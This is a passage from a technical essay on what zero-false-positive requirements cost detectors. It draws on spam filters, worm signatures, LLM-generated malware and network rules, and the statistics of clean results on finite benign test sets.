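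At its own threshold, DSPAM lost about 1% of legitimate mail and missed about 1% of spam. Cutting the loss of legitimate mail to 0.1% would have made it miss 88.8% of spam. The Beijing filter had a lower AUROC but missed far less spam when losing 0.1% of legitimate mail, so someone choosing between the two by AUROC would have picked the worse one for a strict limit on lost mail.

AUROC hides such differences, as it did for the jailbreak detector MTK, because false-positive rates from 0% to 0.1% make up only a thousandth of the ROC curve's horizontal axis. A filter that catches nothing in that range loses at most 0.001 in AUROC.

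Two versions of SpamBayes make the point even more clearly. Their AUROCs were 0.9984 and 0.9982, according to TREC's *tam* results, which cover the entries by Tony Meyer of Massey University. The versions swapped places as the budget shrank:

| Legitimate mail lost | Spam missed, version 1 | Spam missed, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6% | 1.3% |
| 0.1% | 6.9% | 27.4% |
| 0.01% | 12.6% | 97.3% |

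At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, a filter can misclassify only about four legitimate messages in this collection. A handful of high-scoring legitimate emails made one version almost useless at that rate, although it had been slightly better at 1%. Even the winning filter, from the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia, missed 9.9% of spam at 0.01%, more than five times as much as at 0.1%.

Performance this close to zero false positives is also hard to measure. TREC estimated that the filter SpamProbe would let through 0.65% of spam if it lost 1% of legitimate mail, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.57% to 0.73%. If it lost only 0.01% of legitimate mail, the estimate rose to 15%, with an interval of 2% to 59%. Nearly 40,000 legitimate messages were too few to tell whether SpamProbe was good or bad at that setting.

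In a smaller test, on a private mailbox with 6,231 legitimate messages and 775 spam messages, three filters flagged no legitimate mail at their own thresholds, according to Cormack and Lynam's results. A version of SpamAssassin missed 15% of the spam, a version of DSPAM missed 44%, and Bogofilter missed 73%. In Mr. X's mailbox, where Bogofilter flagged 0.08% of legitimate mail, it had missed only 6.5% of the spam.

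In *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track*, Cormack (2007) found that both the best and the median filter had improved since the year before, as measured by the area above the ROC curve. That measure is a poor guide to performance at a 0.1% false-positive rate, as DSPAM's results show.

### A zero-error threshold on real mail

Seewald's experiment with SpamAssassin comes closest to a direct test of a zero-error threshold. SpamAssassin adds up points from more than 500 hand-written rules and from a Bayesian filter, which learns from examples much as Graham's did. Seewald used machine learning to set the point values and compared several ways to stop the system from flagging legitimate mail.

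One method raised the threshold until the filter flagged no legitimate message in the training data, except any that had the maximum score. Another left the threshold unchanged, gave the Bayesian filter every message that the system had got wrong in training, and then recalculated the points. Seewald trained both on half of each colleague's mailbox and a separate set of spam and legitimate mail, then tested them on the other half of each mailbox. Seewald used another 1,011 spam messages to estimate missed spam.

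On the largest mailbox, which held 2,163 legitimate messages, the results were as follows:

| Method | Legitimate mail lost in testing | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the threshold to zero training errors | 0.14% | 45.5% |
| Retrain on all training errors | 0.23% | 2.7% |

The higher threshold saved about two more legitimate messages out of 2,163, but let through about 430 more of the 1,011 spam messages. Seewald then weighted the errors by their consequences: 1 for a missed spam, 50 for a lost mailing-list message, 500 for a lost business email and 1,000 for a sensitive personal one. The weighted total for deleting all the spam by hand was about 17 times that of the retrained filter, but only twice that of the filter with the raised threshold. Retraining was therefore much better, even with lost legitimate mail weighted so heavily.

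The drop in detection depended on a few legitimate messages. On the smallest mailbox, the filter made no errors on legitimate training mail, so the threshold did not have to be raised and the filter missed only 2.1% of the spam. On the third mailbox, the threshold was raised and the filter missed 7.3%. Even with thresholds that produced no errors on legitimate training mail, the method misclassified between 0.14% and 0.63% of legitimate messages as spam in testing.

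### Training for very low false-positive rates

Designers train most spam filters to do well on all messages, then raise the threshold to protect legitimate mail. Yih and colleagues argued that this wastes effort because the training doesn't focus on the messages that matter at a strict threshold. Their paper, presented at a 2006 conference on email and spam, tests two ways to improve the part of the ROC curve where false positive rates are low.

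The first method gives legitimate mail more weight in training. Yih and colleagues counted each legitimate message ten times as heavily as each spam message. For some learning methods, this has the same effect as raising the threshold. But with logistic regression, which scores a message by adding up a weight for each word, it can change the order of the scores. If each message is a point on a plane, the filter draws a straight line between spam and legitimate mail. Changing the threshold moves the line without tilting it, so the order of the messages stays the same. Counting legitimate mail more heavily can tilt the line, which changes the order and therefore the ROC curve.

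With Naive Bayes, the family of methods that includes Graham's filter, the benefit comes from how the filter handles rare words. Suppose one word never appears in ten legitimate messages and another appears once. The filter adds one to each count to avoid probabilities of zero, which gives estimates of 1/11 and 2/11. The second word looks twice as typical of legitimate mail as the first. If every legitimate message counts ten times, the estimates become 1/101 and 11/101. The ratio rises from 2 to 11, so a single appearance in legitimate mail does far more to keep messages containing that word from being marked as spam.

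The second method trains two filters in sequence:

1. Train a first filter on all the messages.
2. Discard every message, spam or legitimate, to which this filter gives a low score.
3. Train a second filter on the messages that remain.
4. Score a new message with the first filter, and use the second filter only if the first score is above the cut-off.

Step 2 removes legitimate mail that is easy to recognise and spam that a strict filter would miss anyway. This leaves the second filter mainly to separate the remaining spam from legitimate mail that resembles it. Yih and colleagues split the data into ten parts and scored each part with a filter trained on the other nine, because a filter makes almost no mistakes on its own training data.

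The second filter learned to weight some words differently from the first. The first filter gave "unsubscribe" and "click" high spam weights because most personal mail does not contain them. These words are probably less informative among suspicious-looking messages, since legitimate newsletters contain them too.

Yih and colleagues trained the filters on 765,000 Hotmail messages from July to November 2005 and tested them on 150,000 from the first half of December. More than 100,000 volunteers had labelled their own mail. The filters used only words from the subject line and body. The figures below are approximate reductions in missed spam compared with ordinary training at the same false-positive rate.

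| Method | Logistic regression | Naive Bayes |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight on legitimate mail | 18% | 10% |
| Two filters in sequence | 18% | 25% |
| Both together | just over 20% | up to 40% |

These reductions are relative, so a 20% reduction would take a filter from missing 50 of 100 spam messages to missing 40. The 40% figure applies only to part of the range. For Naive Bayes at false-positive rates below 6%, two filters in sequence did better without the extra weighting.

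Yih and colleagues plotted false-positive rates from 2% to 14%, which are very high for a spam filter, so their results do not cover a limit of zero or a typical near-zero limit. They said they used this range because the filter was one component of a larger system with other protections for legitimate mail, and because most apparent false positives at rates of 3% or below were really labelling errors. The experiment supports training a detector for the range of false-positive rates in which it will operate, but it cannot show how large the gain would be at 0.1%.

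The two-filter method improves recall partly by giving up on the spam that looks most like legitimate mail. That is reasonable for spam, where one missed advertisement is much like another. But a misuse detector trained this way could catch more harmful requests overall while learning nothing from the best-disguised ones, which may include some of the most dangerous.

A better representation of the text can help even more than choosing different training examples. In *Raising the Baseline for High-Precision Text Classifiers*, Kołcz and Yih (2007) traced many of Naive Bayes's high-scoring errors to overconfidence. The method treats each word as independent evidence, so a long legitimate message with many related, slightly suspicious words can get an extreme score. They averaged the evidence from the words instead of adding it up, and gave more weight to informative words. A message with only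 ambiguous words could then no longer score very high.

Kołcz and Yih measured average recall over false-positive rates from 0% to 10%. On the Hotmail data, it rose from 25% with standard Naive Bayes to 60% with the improved method, and on the TREC 2005 data it rose from 82% to 94%. The messages and labels were the same for both methods, so the gain came entirely from better scoring. On the Hotmail data, the improved method also beat logistic regression and support vector machines, which are more complex and both averaged under 50%. Kołcz and Yih thought these two methods might have learned too much from the mistaken labels.

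Malware detection often requires false-positive rates of 0.01% or lower, far below the range in the Hotmail experiments. One way to catch more malware at such rates is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is, for example by combining several models, which can reveal files whose high scores are unreliable. On a large dataset from the security company Sophos, this raised recall from about 69% to 80% at a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000. That rate would still allow ten false alarms in a million benign files, so it does not meet a zero-error requirement.

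## How a zero-error test selects narrow detection rules

When a developer has to delete or narrow written rules to pass a zero-error test, the loss in detection depends on the rules. Applying the test to one set of professional email rules would remove about 90% of their correct matches, but a set of malware rules that had passed such a test still caught 94% of later malware.

### A toy rule set

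Suppose a developer tests six rules on 100 attacks and 1,000 harmless items. One broad rule matches 60 attacks and one harmless item. Five narrow rules match three attacks each and no harmless items. No two of the six rules match the same attack. A zero-error test requires the developer to discard the broad rule and keep the narrow ones, which together catch 15 attacks. All six rules would have caught 75 attacks, with one false alarm.

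Discarding the broad rule may still be the right decision. If it really flags one harmless item in 1,000, and one request in 100,000 is harmful, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms for every six attacks it caught. A team that checks every flag by hand might not want it. But a rule that matched only two attacks and one harmless item would also fail the zero-error test.

The size of the benign set matters for rules as it does for thresholds. A rule that flags a share f of all harmless items passes a test on n random ones with probability (1 − f)^n:

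| Rule's true false-positive rate | Passes 100 harmless items | Passes 1,000 | Passes 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Broad rules tend to match more harmless items as well as more attacks, so testing against a larger benign set usually leaves a narrower collection of rules. But a broad rule can still pass a very large test if it is based on something that many attacks contain and harmless items almost never do.

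The developer could also repair the broad rule. Suppose it flags anything with feature A, which 60 attacks and one harmless item have. The developer could require feature B as well, which removes the false match if the harmless item lacks B. But if only 24 of the 60 attacks have B, the rule now catches only 24. The developer could instead exempt anything with feature C, which the harmless item has. If six of the 60 attacks also have C, the rule still catches 54. Both repaired rules pass the gate, so the developer has to count the attacks each one catches to see which is better.

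If each repair adds a condition that keeps 80% of the attacks the rule still matched, a rule that first matched 60 attacks will match about 20 after five repairs.

### Narrow rules and brittle rules

A rule is narrow if it covers few current attacks, and brittle if it stops matching when an attack changes slightly. A rule that lists the web address of one fraudulent shop is both. A rule for an unusual technique may match only a handful of attacks but keep matching as long as anyone uses the technique, so it is narrow without being brittle. A rule based on a stock phrase in thousands of scam emails is broad but brittle, and keyword rules for AI prompts can be brittle too.

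Testing a rule on a benign set doesn't show whether the rule is narrow or brittle, because the set contains no attacks. The developer needs to test the rule on a wide collection of attacks to find out how narrow it is, and on altered versions of those attacks to find out how brittle it is.

Adding conditions tends to make a rule both narrower and more brittle. Each required feature excludes attacks that lack it and gives a changed attack one more way to stop matching. Suppose a small change to an attack has a 10% chance of removing any given feature. A rule that requires one feature still matches 90% of the changed attacks, while a rule that requires five matches about 59%, if the features disappear independently. The exception is a feature that the attack needs in order to work, because every working version of the attack has it.

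### Worm signatures tested on innocent traffic

Network security researchers ran into this problem in the early 2000s, when they tried to generate signatures for internet worms automatically. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and a signature is a pattern that identifies its traffic. The first systems looked for one unbroken string of bytes that all copies of a worm shared. A short string was likely to appear in innocent traffic too, while a long one missed any copy in which part of the string had changed.

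In *Polygraph*, Newsome, Karp and Song (2005) combined several short strings instead. A worm has to exploit a flaw in a program, and they found that nearly all of the more than fifteen flaws they surveyed could be exploited only with certain fixed bytes. Innocent traffic might contain any one of these strings, but it rarely contains all of them.

Polygraph starts with a pool of suspicious connections and a pool of innocent ones, and builds its signatures by merging:

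1. Give each suspicious connection its own signature, which matches only that connection.
2. For every pair of groups, work out the signature that would cover both, using only the strings they have in common.
3. Measure how often each merged signature matches the innocent pool.
4. Merge the pair with the lowest false-positive rate, and repeat.
5. Stop when every possible merger would cause too many false positives.

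With a stricter false-positive limit, merging therefore stops earlier and leaves more signatures, each of them narrower. Newsome and colleagues set their limit slightly above zero.

They tested the method on worms they had built from three real exploits, filling every byte that the exploit did not need with random values. For one exploit, against the web server Apache, they measured false positives on 125,301 innocent connections recorded later than the training pool:

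| Signature | Innocent connections matched | Worm copies missed |
|---|---|---|
| Longest shared string | 92.5% | 0% |
| Best single string | 0.008% (about 10) | 0% |
| All shared strings, in any order | 0.0024% (about 3) | 0% |
| All shared strings, in a fixed order | 0.0008% (about 1) | 0% |

Here the extra conditions removed nine of the ten false matches and lost no attacks, because the exploit could not work without those strings. A developer who knows which features an attack depends on can add conditions to a rule without making it miss more attacks.

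When the method had only two copies of the worm to learn from, its signatures missed 100% of later copies, but with three or more it produced the right signature every time. Two copies share some bytes by accident, and the signature treated these as essential. Testing on innocent traffic cannot reveal this mistake, because each accidental condition makes a match with innocent traffic less likely. Such conditions therefore improve a signature's result on a false-positive test while making it miss more copies of the worm. Newsome and colleagues dealt with this by requiring at least three examples for each signature.

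They also tried signatures that give each string a score and flag a connection if the total is high enough. When they made the worm copies share more accidental patterns, the signatures that required every string needed more examples before they worked. The scored signatures were unaffected because they can match without every string. They were less precise on the Apache exploit, though. The researchers set the threshold to allow at most 0.001% false positives in the training pool, but the signature matched 0.008% of the later traffic.

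Wrong labels can also keep the system from producing a good signature, because attack-like traffic in the innocent pool makes the correct signature appear to cause false positives. Newsome and colleagues suggested using innocent traffic recorded about a month earlier, before a new worm was likely to be circulating.

### A proved cost of never raising a false alarm

Random variation is easier to cope with than an opponent who chooses each attack to mislead the system. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, proved how many mistakes such an opponent can force. Their theorems rest on these assumptions:

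- A fixed set of n strings identifies the attack. An item is malicious if it contains all n and harmless otherwise.
- For each of the n strings, the learning program has r candidates that look equally plausible, only one of which is right. That makes r^n possible signatures.
- The program classifies one item at a time, immediately learns the correct answer, and can then revise its signature however it likes.
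- Every label is correct, and the opponent knows what type of program it faces.

Under these assumptions, an opponent can force any deterministic program to make at least n log₂ r mistakes. If the program may never raise a false alarm, the opponent can force at least n(r − 1) missed attacks. With five strings (n = 5) and 64 candidates for each (r = 64), the first bound is 30 mistakes of either type and the second is 315 missed attacks.

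The gap arises because false alarms carry information. Suppose the opponent presents an item that contains half of the remaining candidates for one string and all the candidates for the other four. Whatever the program predicts, the correct answer eliminates half of the candidates for that string. Six mistakes are enough to cut 64 candidates to one, so 30 mistakes are enough to identify all five strings.

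A program that may never raise a false alarm must leave an item unflagged if any signature still possible would make it harmless. The opponent can send attacks that each omit just one wrong candidate. The program misses each attack and rules out only the omitted candidate. There are 63 wrong candidates for each of five strings, so the program misses 315 attacks before only the true signature remains.

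Allowing a few false alarms lowers the bound on misses. If a program must raise fewer than t false alarms, where t is smaller than n, the opponent can force at least (n − t)(r − 1) misses. In the example, t = 3 gives at least 126 misses.

If no attack may ever get through, the opponent can force far more errors, with r^n − 1 false alarms, or more than a billion in the example. An attack contains all the right strings and so narrows the possibilities quickly, whereas a harmless item may rule out only one combination out of a billion.

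The bounds describe the worst case. They weaken when attacks have little in common with normal traffic, provided the program only has to be right about attacks and about harmless items that occur regularly. If no more than half of the signature's strings ever appear together in normal traffic, the general bound for a common class of programs falls from 30 mistakes to six. The bounds also assume, in the defender's favor, that the true signature never changes and that the program learns from every miss, so the mistakes eventually stop. In practice, an attack may get through unnoticed, and a fixed list of rules then keeps missing the same attacks.

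### Email rules written by people and by a machine

The email security company Sublime Security has a language-model system, ADÉ, that writes detection rules. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) compares its rules with human-written ones by breadth and false matches. The researchers removed one human-written rule at a time from the system's knowledge base, gave the system a single malicious message that the missing rule would have caught, and had it write a replacement. They then ran both versions on about 45,000 emails the company had received for analysis over 14 days. The table gives the number of malicious and harmless messages each rule matched.

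| Threat | Human rule: malicious | Human rule: harmless | Machine rule: malicious | Machine rule: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with mismatched reply address | 1,557 | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Phone scam in a PDF | 756 | 9 | 31 | 0 |
| Fake voicemail | 304 | 40 | 6 | 0 |
| Script in an attached image | 276 | 0 | 239 | 0 |
| Fake photo sharing | 231 | 9 | 202 | 0 |
| Piano giveaway scam | 99 | 1 | 38 | 0 |
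| Microsoft Dynamics 365 phishing | 57 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Coinbase impersonation | 33 | 2 | 116 | 16 |
| File hidden in a web page | 14 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Explicit group invitation | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Lookalike domain | 8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 3,345 | 66 | 740 | 16 |

The totals add up matches across rules, so a message that matched two rules counts twice. The human rules had more than four times as many true matches as the machine rules, at almost the same precision (98.1% against 97.9%). Ten of the eleven machine rules matched no harmless messages. The exception, a rule for Coinbase impersonation, was also the only machine rule that matched more malicious messages than its human counterpart.

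Sublime Security did not use a zero-error gate, but the table shows what one would have done. Only three of the eleven rules written by human experts matched no harmless mail, and those three account for 343 of the 3,345 true matches. The gate would have removed the other 3,002 true matches to avoid 66 false ones, or about 45 for each false match avoided. The business fraud rule would have been the largest loss, with 1,557 true matches and one false match. Ten machine-written rules would have passed, with 624 true matches, so a team that applied the gate to both sets would have found the machine's rules more useful than the experts'.

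The comparison doesn't prove that pressure to avoid false alarms made the machine's rules narrow. ADÉ worked from one message per rule, while the human authors had seen large collections of mail and were trying to cover a whole type of behaviour. ADÉ searches old mail and revises each rule until the results are acceptable, which probably favours narrow rules. But it has no formal requirement of zero false positives. The human authors also had less reason to avoid every false match, because a match normally sends a message for further checks rather than blocking it.

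Two of the machine's rules caught many malicious messages with no false matches. The rule for Microsoft Dynamics 365 phishing found 56, compared with 57 for the human rule, and the rule for scripts in attached images found 239, compared with 276. The human rules had no false matches either, so these threats were probably easy to tell apart from ordinary mail.

Bertiger and colleagues scored brittleness separately, from 0 to 100. A rule scores higher if it relies on exact strings, such as particular domains or addresses, and lower if it relies on behaviour, the sender's reputation or approximate matches. The machine's rules were much narrower than the human ones but not noticeably more brittle, averaging 69.1 against 68.8. The widest gap was on Coinbase impersonation, where the machine's broader rule scored 71.7 and the human rule 59.8. These scores come from reading the rules, not from testing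 them on altered attacks, which the researchers planned to do later.

Sublime Security's accuracy measure can also favour narrow rules. It averages a rule's precision with the share of its matches that are malicious and no other rule found. Neither part depends on how many malicious messages the rule finds overall. The machine's fake-voicemail rule found six and scored 0.917, while the human rule found 304 and scored 0.826. The researchers chose this measure because nobody knows how many attacks got past all the rules.

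Amazon's web-attack detection system *RuleForge* checks that its rules aren't too narrow. It runs most candidate rules on a sample of up to five billion records of real web traffic, and a rule goes forward only if it matches between 10 and 500 internet addresses. The lower limit rejects rules that would pass any false-positive test because they find almost nothing. In an earlier test on ten artificial requests, a rule can misclassify two and still pass, because the language model that writes the requests sometimes labels them wrongly.

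### Malware rules that passed the test and stayed broad

The best evidence that a zero-error gate need not ruin a rule set comes from *Trident*. Its researchers used reports from sandboxes, which are isolated computers that run a suspicious program and record what it does. Gemini read the reports on 4,307 malware samples and wrote 13,998 rules for behaviour that seemed to separate malware from ordinary software. The researchers kept a rule only if it passed five tests:

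- It had correct syntax.
- It matched the sample that inspired it.
- It matched none of 7,006 harmless programs.
- It caused errors on fewer than 10% of the files.
- It finished within five minutes.

This test rejects any rule that makes even one error, and 8,648 rules passed. All five tests together removed 38% of the rules, so at most 38% were removed for false matches.

The researchers then flagged any program that matched at least one surviving rule. Over the following twelve months of data, this caught 94.2% of malware. Three machine-learning models that used the same type of report caught between 89.0% and 92.5%. When Gemini judged a sample of reports without rules, it caught 96.2% of malware but also flagged 8.8% of harmless programs. Turning its judgments into rules and filtering them therefore lowered recall by about two percentage points.

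The surviving rules flagged 1.6% of harmless programs in later months, and 3.5% in the worst month. None of the 8,648 rules had matched a harmless program in the test, but each added another chance of a false match later. *Trident* is therefore evidence that a zero-error test can leave a broad set of rules, but not that those rules will produce no false positives later.

These rules probably stayed broad partly because they describe behaviour. Malware authors can easily change a file's size or the text inside it, but have more trouble finding a new way to survive a restart or hide files. Different families of malware also share such behaviour. Several rules caught a sample of fynloski, a family that first appeared four months after the training data ended, because it behaved like three older families. A decision-tree model that looked only at static properties of the file missed the same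 sample.

Having many rules also helped catch more attacks. Gemini wrote rules for each sample separately, so it often described the same behaviour many times in slightly different ways. If one version of a rule failed because it was slightly too general, a narrower version could survive. Grouping the surviving rules by name produced 704 groups averaging about ten rules each, plus 1,692 rules that resembled no other. In the toy example, five narrow rules caught 15 attacks, but 30 such rules would have caught 90 if each matched different attacks.

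Gemini's general knowledge probably also helped it avoid rules based on coincidences. *Trident* cites a malware dataset in which "Spotify" appeared in 3% of all samples, and all of those were malware. A rule that flagged the word would have passed a zero-error test on that data. A statistical learner would probably adopt that rule, but a language model can reject it using background knowledge that Spotify is a music service.

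Gemini might have seen the older malware during training, so the researchers repeated the experiment with malware first seen in 2026. They generated new rules from 4,307 samples and caught 93.9% of 589 held-out samples from the same collection. They could not obtain new harmless programs, so they filtered the rules with the old ones and did not measure a new false-positive rate. Some rules may have passed the filter even though they match recent harmless software, which would make recall look higher than it would if the rules had been filtered with recent programs.

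Most of the malware the rules missed had very short sandbox reports. Some malware detects that it is in a sandbox and does nothing suspicious, and some samples crashed. These misses have little to do with the false-positive test, because no rule about behaviour can match a report that records almost no behaviour. The missed samples were also not the ones that most resembled harmless software, which a strict threshold misses first.

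One version of the system also used Gemini to check any program that matched between one and six groups of rules. Each month, it missed between 3% and 7% of malware from known families and between 5% and 26% from new ones. The Gemini check cut false positives from 1.6% to 0.24%, while recall fell only from 94.2% to 93.6%. The complete system, which takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini and the decision-tree model, reached 96.4% recall but still had a false-positive rate of 0.03%.

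### Network rules that report no false alarms

Several systems from 2026 write rules for Suricata, an open-source program that inspects network traffic. The method in *Verification-Guided Specification Synthesis with Large Language Models for Intrusion Detection Rules* had a detection rate of 81.5% and a false-positive rate of 0.0%. It starts from a single attack request. A language model identifies the harmful part of the request and writes a condition to separate it from ordinary values. If the condition also fits an ordinary value, or another check fails, the model receives an explanation and tries again, up to 13 times. If no attempt succeeds, the system produces no rule.

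Without the repeated attempts at refinement, detection fell to 41.3%, but the false-positive rate was still 0.0%. The rival method that detected only 14.7% of attacks failed for a different reason. Many of its rules looked for the wrong text or searched the wrong part of a request, so they could not match even the attack they came from.

The attacks were not held out, so the 81.5% is the share of attacks for which the system wrote a working rule. Each final rule specifies a particular address on the device, a particular field and a condition taken from the observed attack, which makes false alarms unlikely but limits the rule to one flaw. The benign set for the final test was also small, at 281 messages.

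The system had the most difficulty detecting attacks with no distinctive content. Attempts to run commands on a device usually contain unusual characters, which a rule can look for. Requests that bypass a login or extract private information often look like ordinary requests and are harmful because of how the server responds. These two kinds of request made up 75 of the 281 attacks. More harmless examples would not help the system detect them, because the request alone does not contain the evidence.

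*RULEAUTOPILOT* (Ur Rehman, Piplai and Kantarcioglu, 2026) comes closer to testing rules on new attacks. Its system generates Suricata rules from recordings of malware traffic, then checks that each rule matches the original recording and doesn't match any harmless test recordings. When a rule fails, a language model tries up to three times to repair it, and the system drops the rule if the repairs fail. The system therefore keeps only rules with zero false positives on those harmless recordings. The researchers measured the final false-positive rate on a separate set of harmless recordings.

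Across 1,296 malware recordings, the harmless-traffic test cut the average false-positive rate from 0.128% to 0.006%, while recall stayed at 68%. Recall here is the share of suspicious connections flagged by an established set of expert rules that the new rules also flagged, so it doesn't count any that the expert rules missed. Recall probably held steady because few rules matched harmless traffic in the first place. With a simpler prompt without example rules, the measured false-positive rate was 0.000% and recall was 67%.

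Ur Rehman and colleagues also ran the rules from each recording on the other recordings. The generated rules had 57% recall on different samples from the same malware family, close to the 60% for expert rules tested the same way. On other families, recall was 3% for the generated rules and 9% for the expert ones. The generated rules were thus about as broad as the experts' within a family and narrower outside it. Missing evidence also reduced recall here, from 68% on recordings with mostly unencrypted traffic to 45% on those with mostly encrypted traffic, where a rule can match little beyond server names.

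The 0.006% false-positive rate is an average over the small sets of rules that came from individual recordings. It cannot be the rate for all the rules running together, because the researchers tested on fewer than 1,000 harmless recordings, and a single false alarm would put the rate above 0.1%. If a company installed all 1,296 sets and each false alarm fell on a different recording, the combined rate could reach about 8%.

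## What passing a fixed benign set proves about live traffic

A benign reference set is a sample, so a detector that flags nothing in it may still flag harmless requests in live traffic. A clean result puts an upper limit on the detector's false-positive rate (FPR), but that limit is above zero, and it holds only if the examples resemble live traffic and were not used to build the detector.

### What zero errors in n examples shows

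Suppose a developer finishes a detector and then tests it once on n harmless examples. If its true FPR is f, the chance that it flags none of them is (1 − f)^n. The 95% upper bound is the FPR at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − f)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so f ≈ 3/n. After 250 clean examples the true FPR could still be 1.2%, and after 1,000 it could be 0.3%. On a service with 10 million requests a day, almost all of them harmless, those rates would produce about 120,000 and 30,000 false flags a day.

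Several of the zeros reported for real detectors come from samples this small. Maiorano's first keyword rules flagged none of 100 neutral prompts, which is compatible with an FPR of up to 3%. The Horizon-Labs detector in Liu's test flagged none of 339 harmless tool outputs, which is compatible with an FPR of up to about 0.9%. The true rates may be far lower, but these samples are too small to show that. When a 0% rate is published without the number of examples, readers can't calculate an upper limit. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that such a figure may also have been rounded down to zero.

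Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same reasoning to tests in which a model gives no harmful replies, and the arithmetic is identical for false alarms. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 prompts. Lower rates are much harder to tell apart. If harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% seem equally likely beforehand, 520 prompts with no harmful replies reduce the chance of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%.

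If a developer sets the threshold at the highest score in the benign set, any detector, however bad, will make zero errors on that set, so the result is no evidence that the detector works. The future FPR can instead be derived from a fact used in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021): a new harmless example, ranked by score with the n old ones, is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places. Its chance of ranking first, and so of being a false alarm, is therefore 1/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the score distribution, as long as ties are negligible.

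That figure is an average over all the benign sets a developer might have collected. Each developer has only one, and Bates and colleagues warn that some sets are "unlucky". The threshold's true FPR exceeds f only if none of the n examples falls in the highest-scoring share f of harmless traffic, which happens with probability (1 − f)^n. The 95% bound is therefore 3/n again, about three times the average.

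| Harmless examples, none flagged | 95% upper bound on FPR | False flags a day at that bound | Average false flags a day, threshold at highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300,000 | 99,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 | 33 |

### What the examples have to be like

These limits hold only if the examples are independent of one another, they come from the same traffic the detector will run on, and nobody has used them to tune the detector.

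Test examples aren't independent when they are near-copies of each other. If a developer generates 1,000 harmless prompts from 50 templates, a detector that passes one prompt from a template will probably pass the rest. The test then provides little more information than a test on 50 prompts would, and the upper limit on the false-positive rate is closer to 6% than to 0.3%.

The benign set's match with live traffic matters more as the set grows. Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) give a bound in *ConformalGuard*. If a threshold has an expected FPR of α on traffic like the benign set, and live harmless traffic differs from that set by a total variation distance of ε, the expected FPR in use is at most α + ε. If 1% of live harmless requests are of a kind that the benign set lacks, the detector might flag all of them, and adding more examples of the kinds already in the set would not reveal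 it.

Bista and colleagues tested this on email filters with a 1% limit on false positives. They set the threshold for a fine-tuned BERT language model on legitimate mail from Enron, then ran it on legitimate mail from the SpamAssassin collection. It flagged 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when both sets of mail came from SpamAssassin. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a classifier, stayed below 1% when the source changed in either direction.

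Collecting a representative set is difficult because a person or system must confirm that each example is harmless. Bista and colleagues note that confirmed examples come from messages that a system cleared automatically, that analysts reviewed or that customers vouched for, and each route favours some kinds of message. An older detector clears messages that don't look suspicious, so a zero-error gate built on them will lack the odd but harmless messages that cause false alarms.

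The same experiments show that a tuned threshold can miss its target on new emails. Bista and colleagues chose a threshold for Claude that met the 1% budget on the validation emails, but it flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. A threshold set on 2,000 separate legitimate emails flagged 0.8%. Claude returned only 11 different scores, so its false-positive rate moved in large steps. BERT's scores were much finer, and it showed almost no such gap. They advise freezing the whole detector before setting the threshold on fresh harmless examples, and repeating both steps after any change to the model or prompt.

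### Many rules tested on one set

The 3/n limit is for one detector tested once. When a developer tests many rules, some bad ones will pass by luck. For a rule with an FPR of f, the chance of passing, (1 − f)^n, is at most e^(−fn). The chance that at least one of k such rules passes is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, k × e^(−fn). Setting this equal to δ, the risk of error that the developer will accept, gives

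f = (ln k + ln(1/δ)) / n

With k = 1 and δ = 0.05, this is 3/n. The number of rules enters only through its logarithm, so the limit loosens slowly. *Trident* tested 13,998 malware rules on 7,006 harmless programs:

f = (9.55 + 3.00) / 7,006 ≈ 0.18%

With 95% confidence, every rule that passed has an FPR below 0.18%. If only one rule had been tested on the same programs, the limit would have been 0.04%.

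A low FPR limit for each rule doesn't ensure a low combined FPR, which can be as high as the sum of the individual rates. If each of *Trident*'s 8,648 surviving rules flagged two in every million harmless programs, with no overlap between rules, together they would flag 1.7% of harmless programs. Each such rule would have a 98.6% chance of passing a test on 7,006 harmless programs, so the test would remove few of them.

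The surviving rules as a group also flagged none of the 7,006 programs, but their measured FPR in later months was 1.6%. That is almost 40 times the 0.04% limit that 3/n would give. The 3/n limit does not apply to the group because the researchers used those same programs to choose its rules. The test could have left any of 2^13,998 combinations of rules, and with k that large, the formula gives a limit above 100%. Changes in ordinary software over the following year may also explain part of the gap.

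The ranking argument gives a better estimate. If a developer removes one harmless example from the set and filters the rules on the others, the surviving rules will flag the removed example only if it matches a rule that no other example matches. The developer can therefore estimate the combined FPR on new traffic by counting the harmless examples that are the sole reason for rejecting at least one rule, then dividing by n. With a score threshold, only the highest-scoring example counts, so the expected FPR is about 1/n. With thousands of rules, many examples can each be the sole reason for rejecting a rule. An FPR of 1.6% would correspond to about 110 such examples among *Trident*'s 7,006 programs. The estimate is valid only if the developer wrote the rules without looking at the benign set.

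### Revising a rule and testing it again

Developers usually narrow a rule after it fails and run it on the same examples again, so the new version depends on the set that is supposed to test it. In the extreme case, a developer writes a rule that flags everything and then adds an exception for each of the 1,000 harmless examples in the set. The rule passes with zero false positives but flags almost every other harmless item.

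Much less feedback than this can mislead. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predicted labels for a test set and see only a score. They simulated an entrant who knows nothing about the data:

1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no guesses.
2. Keep the sets that score better than half right.
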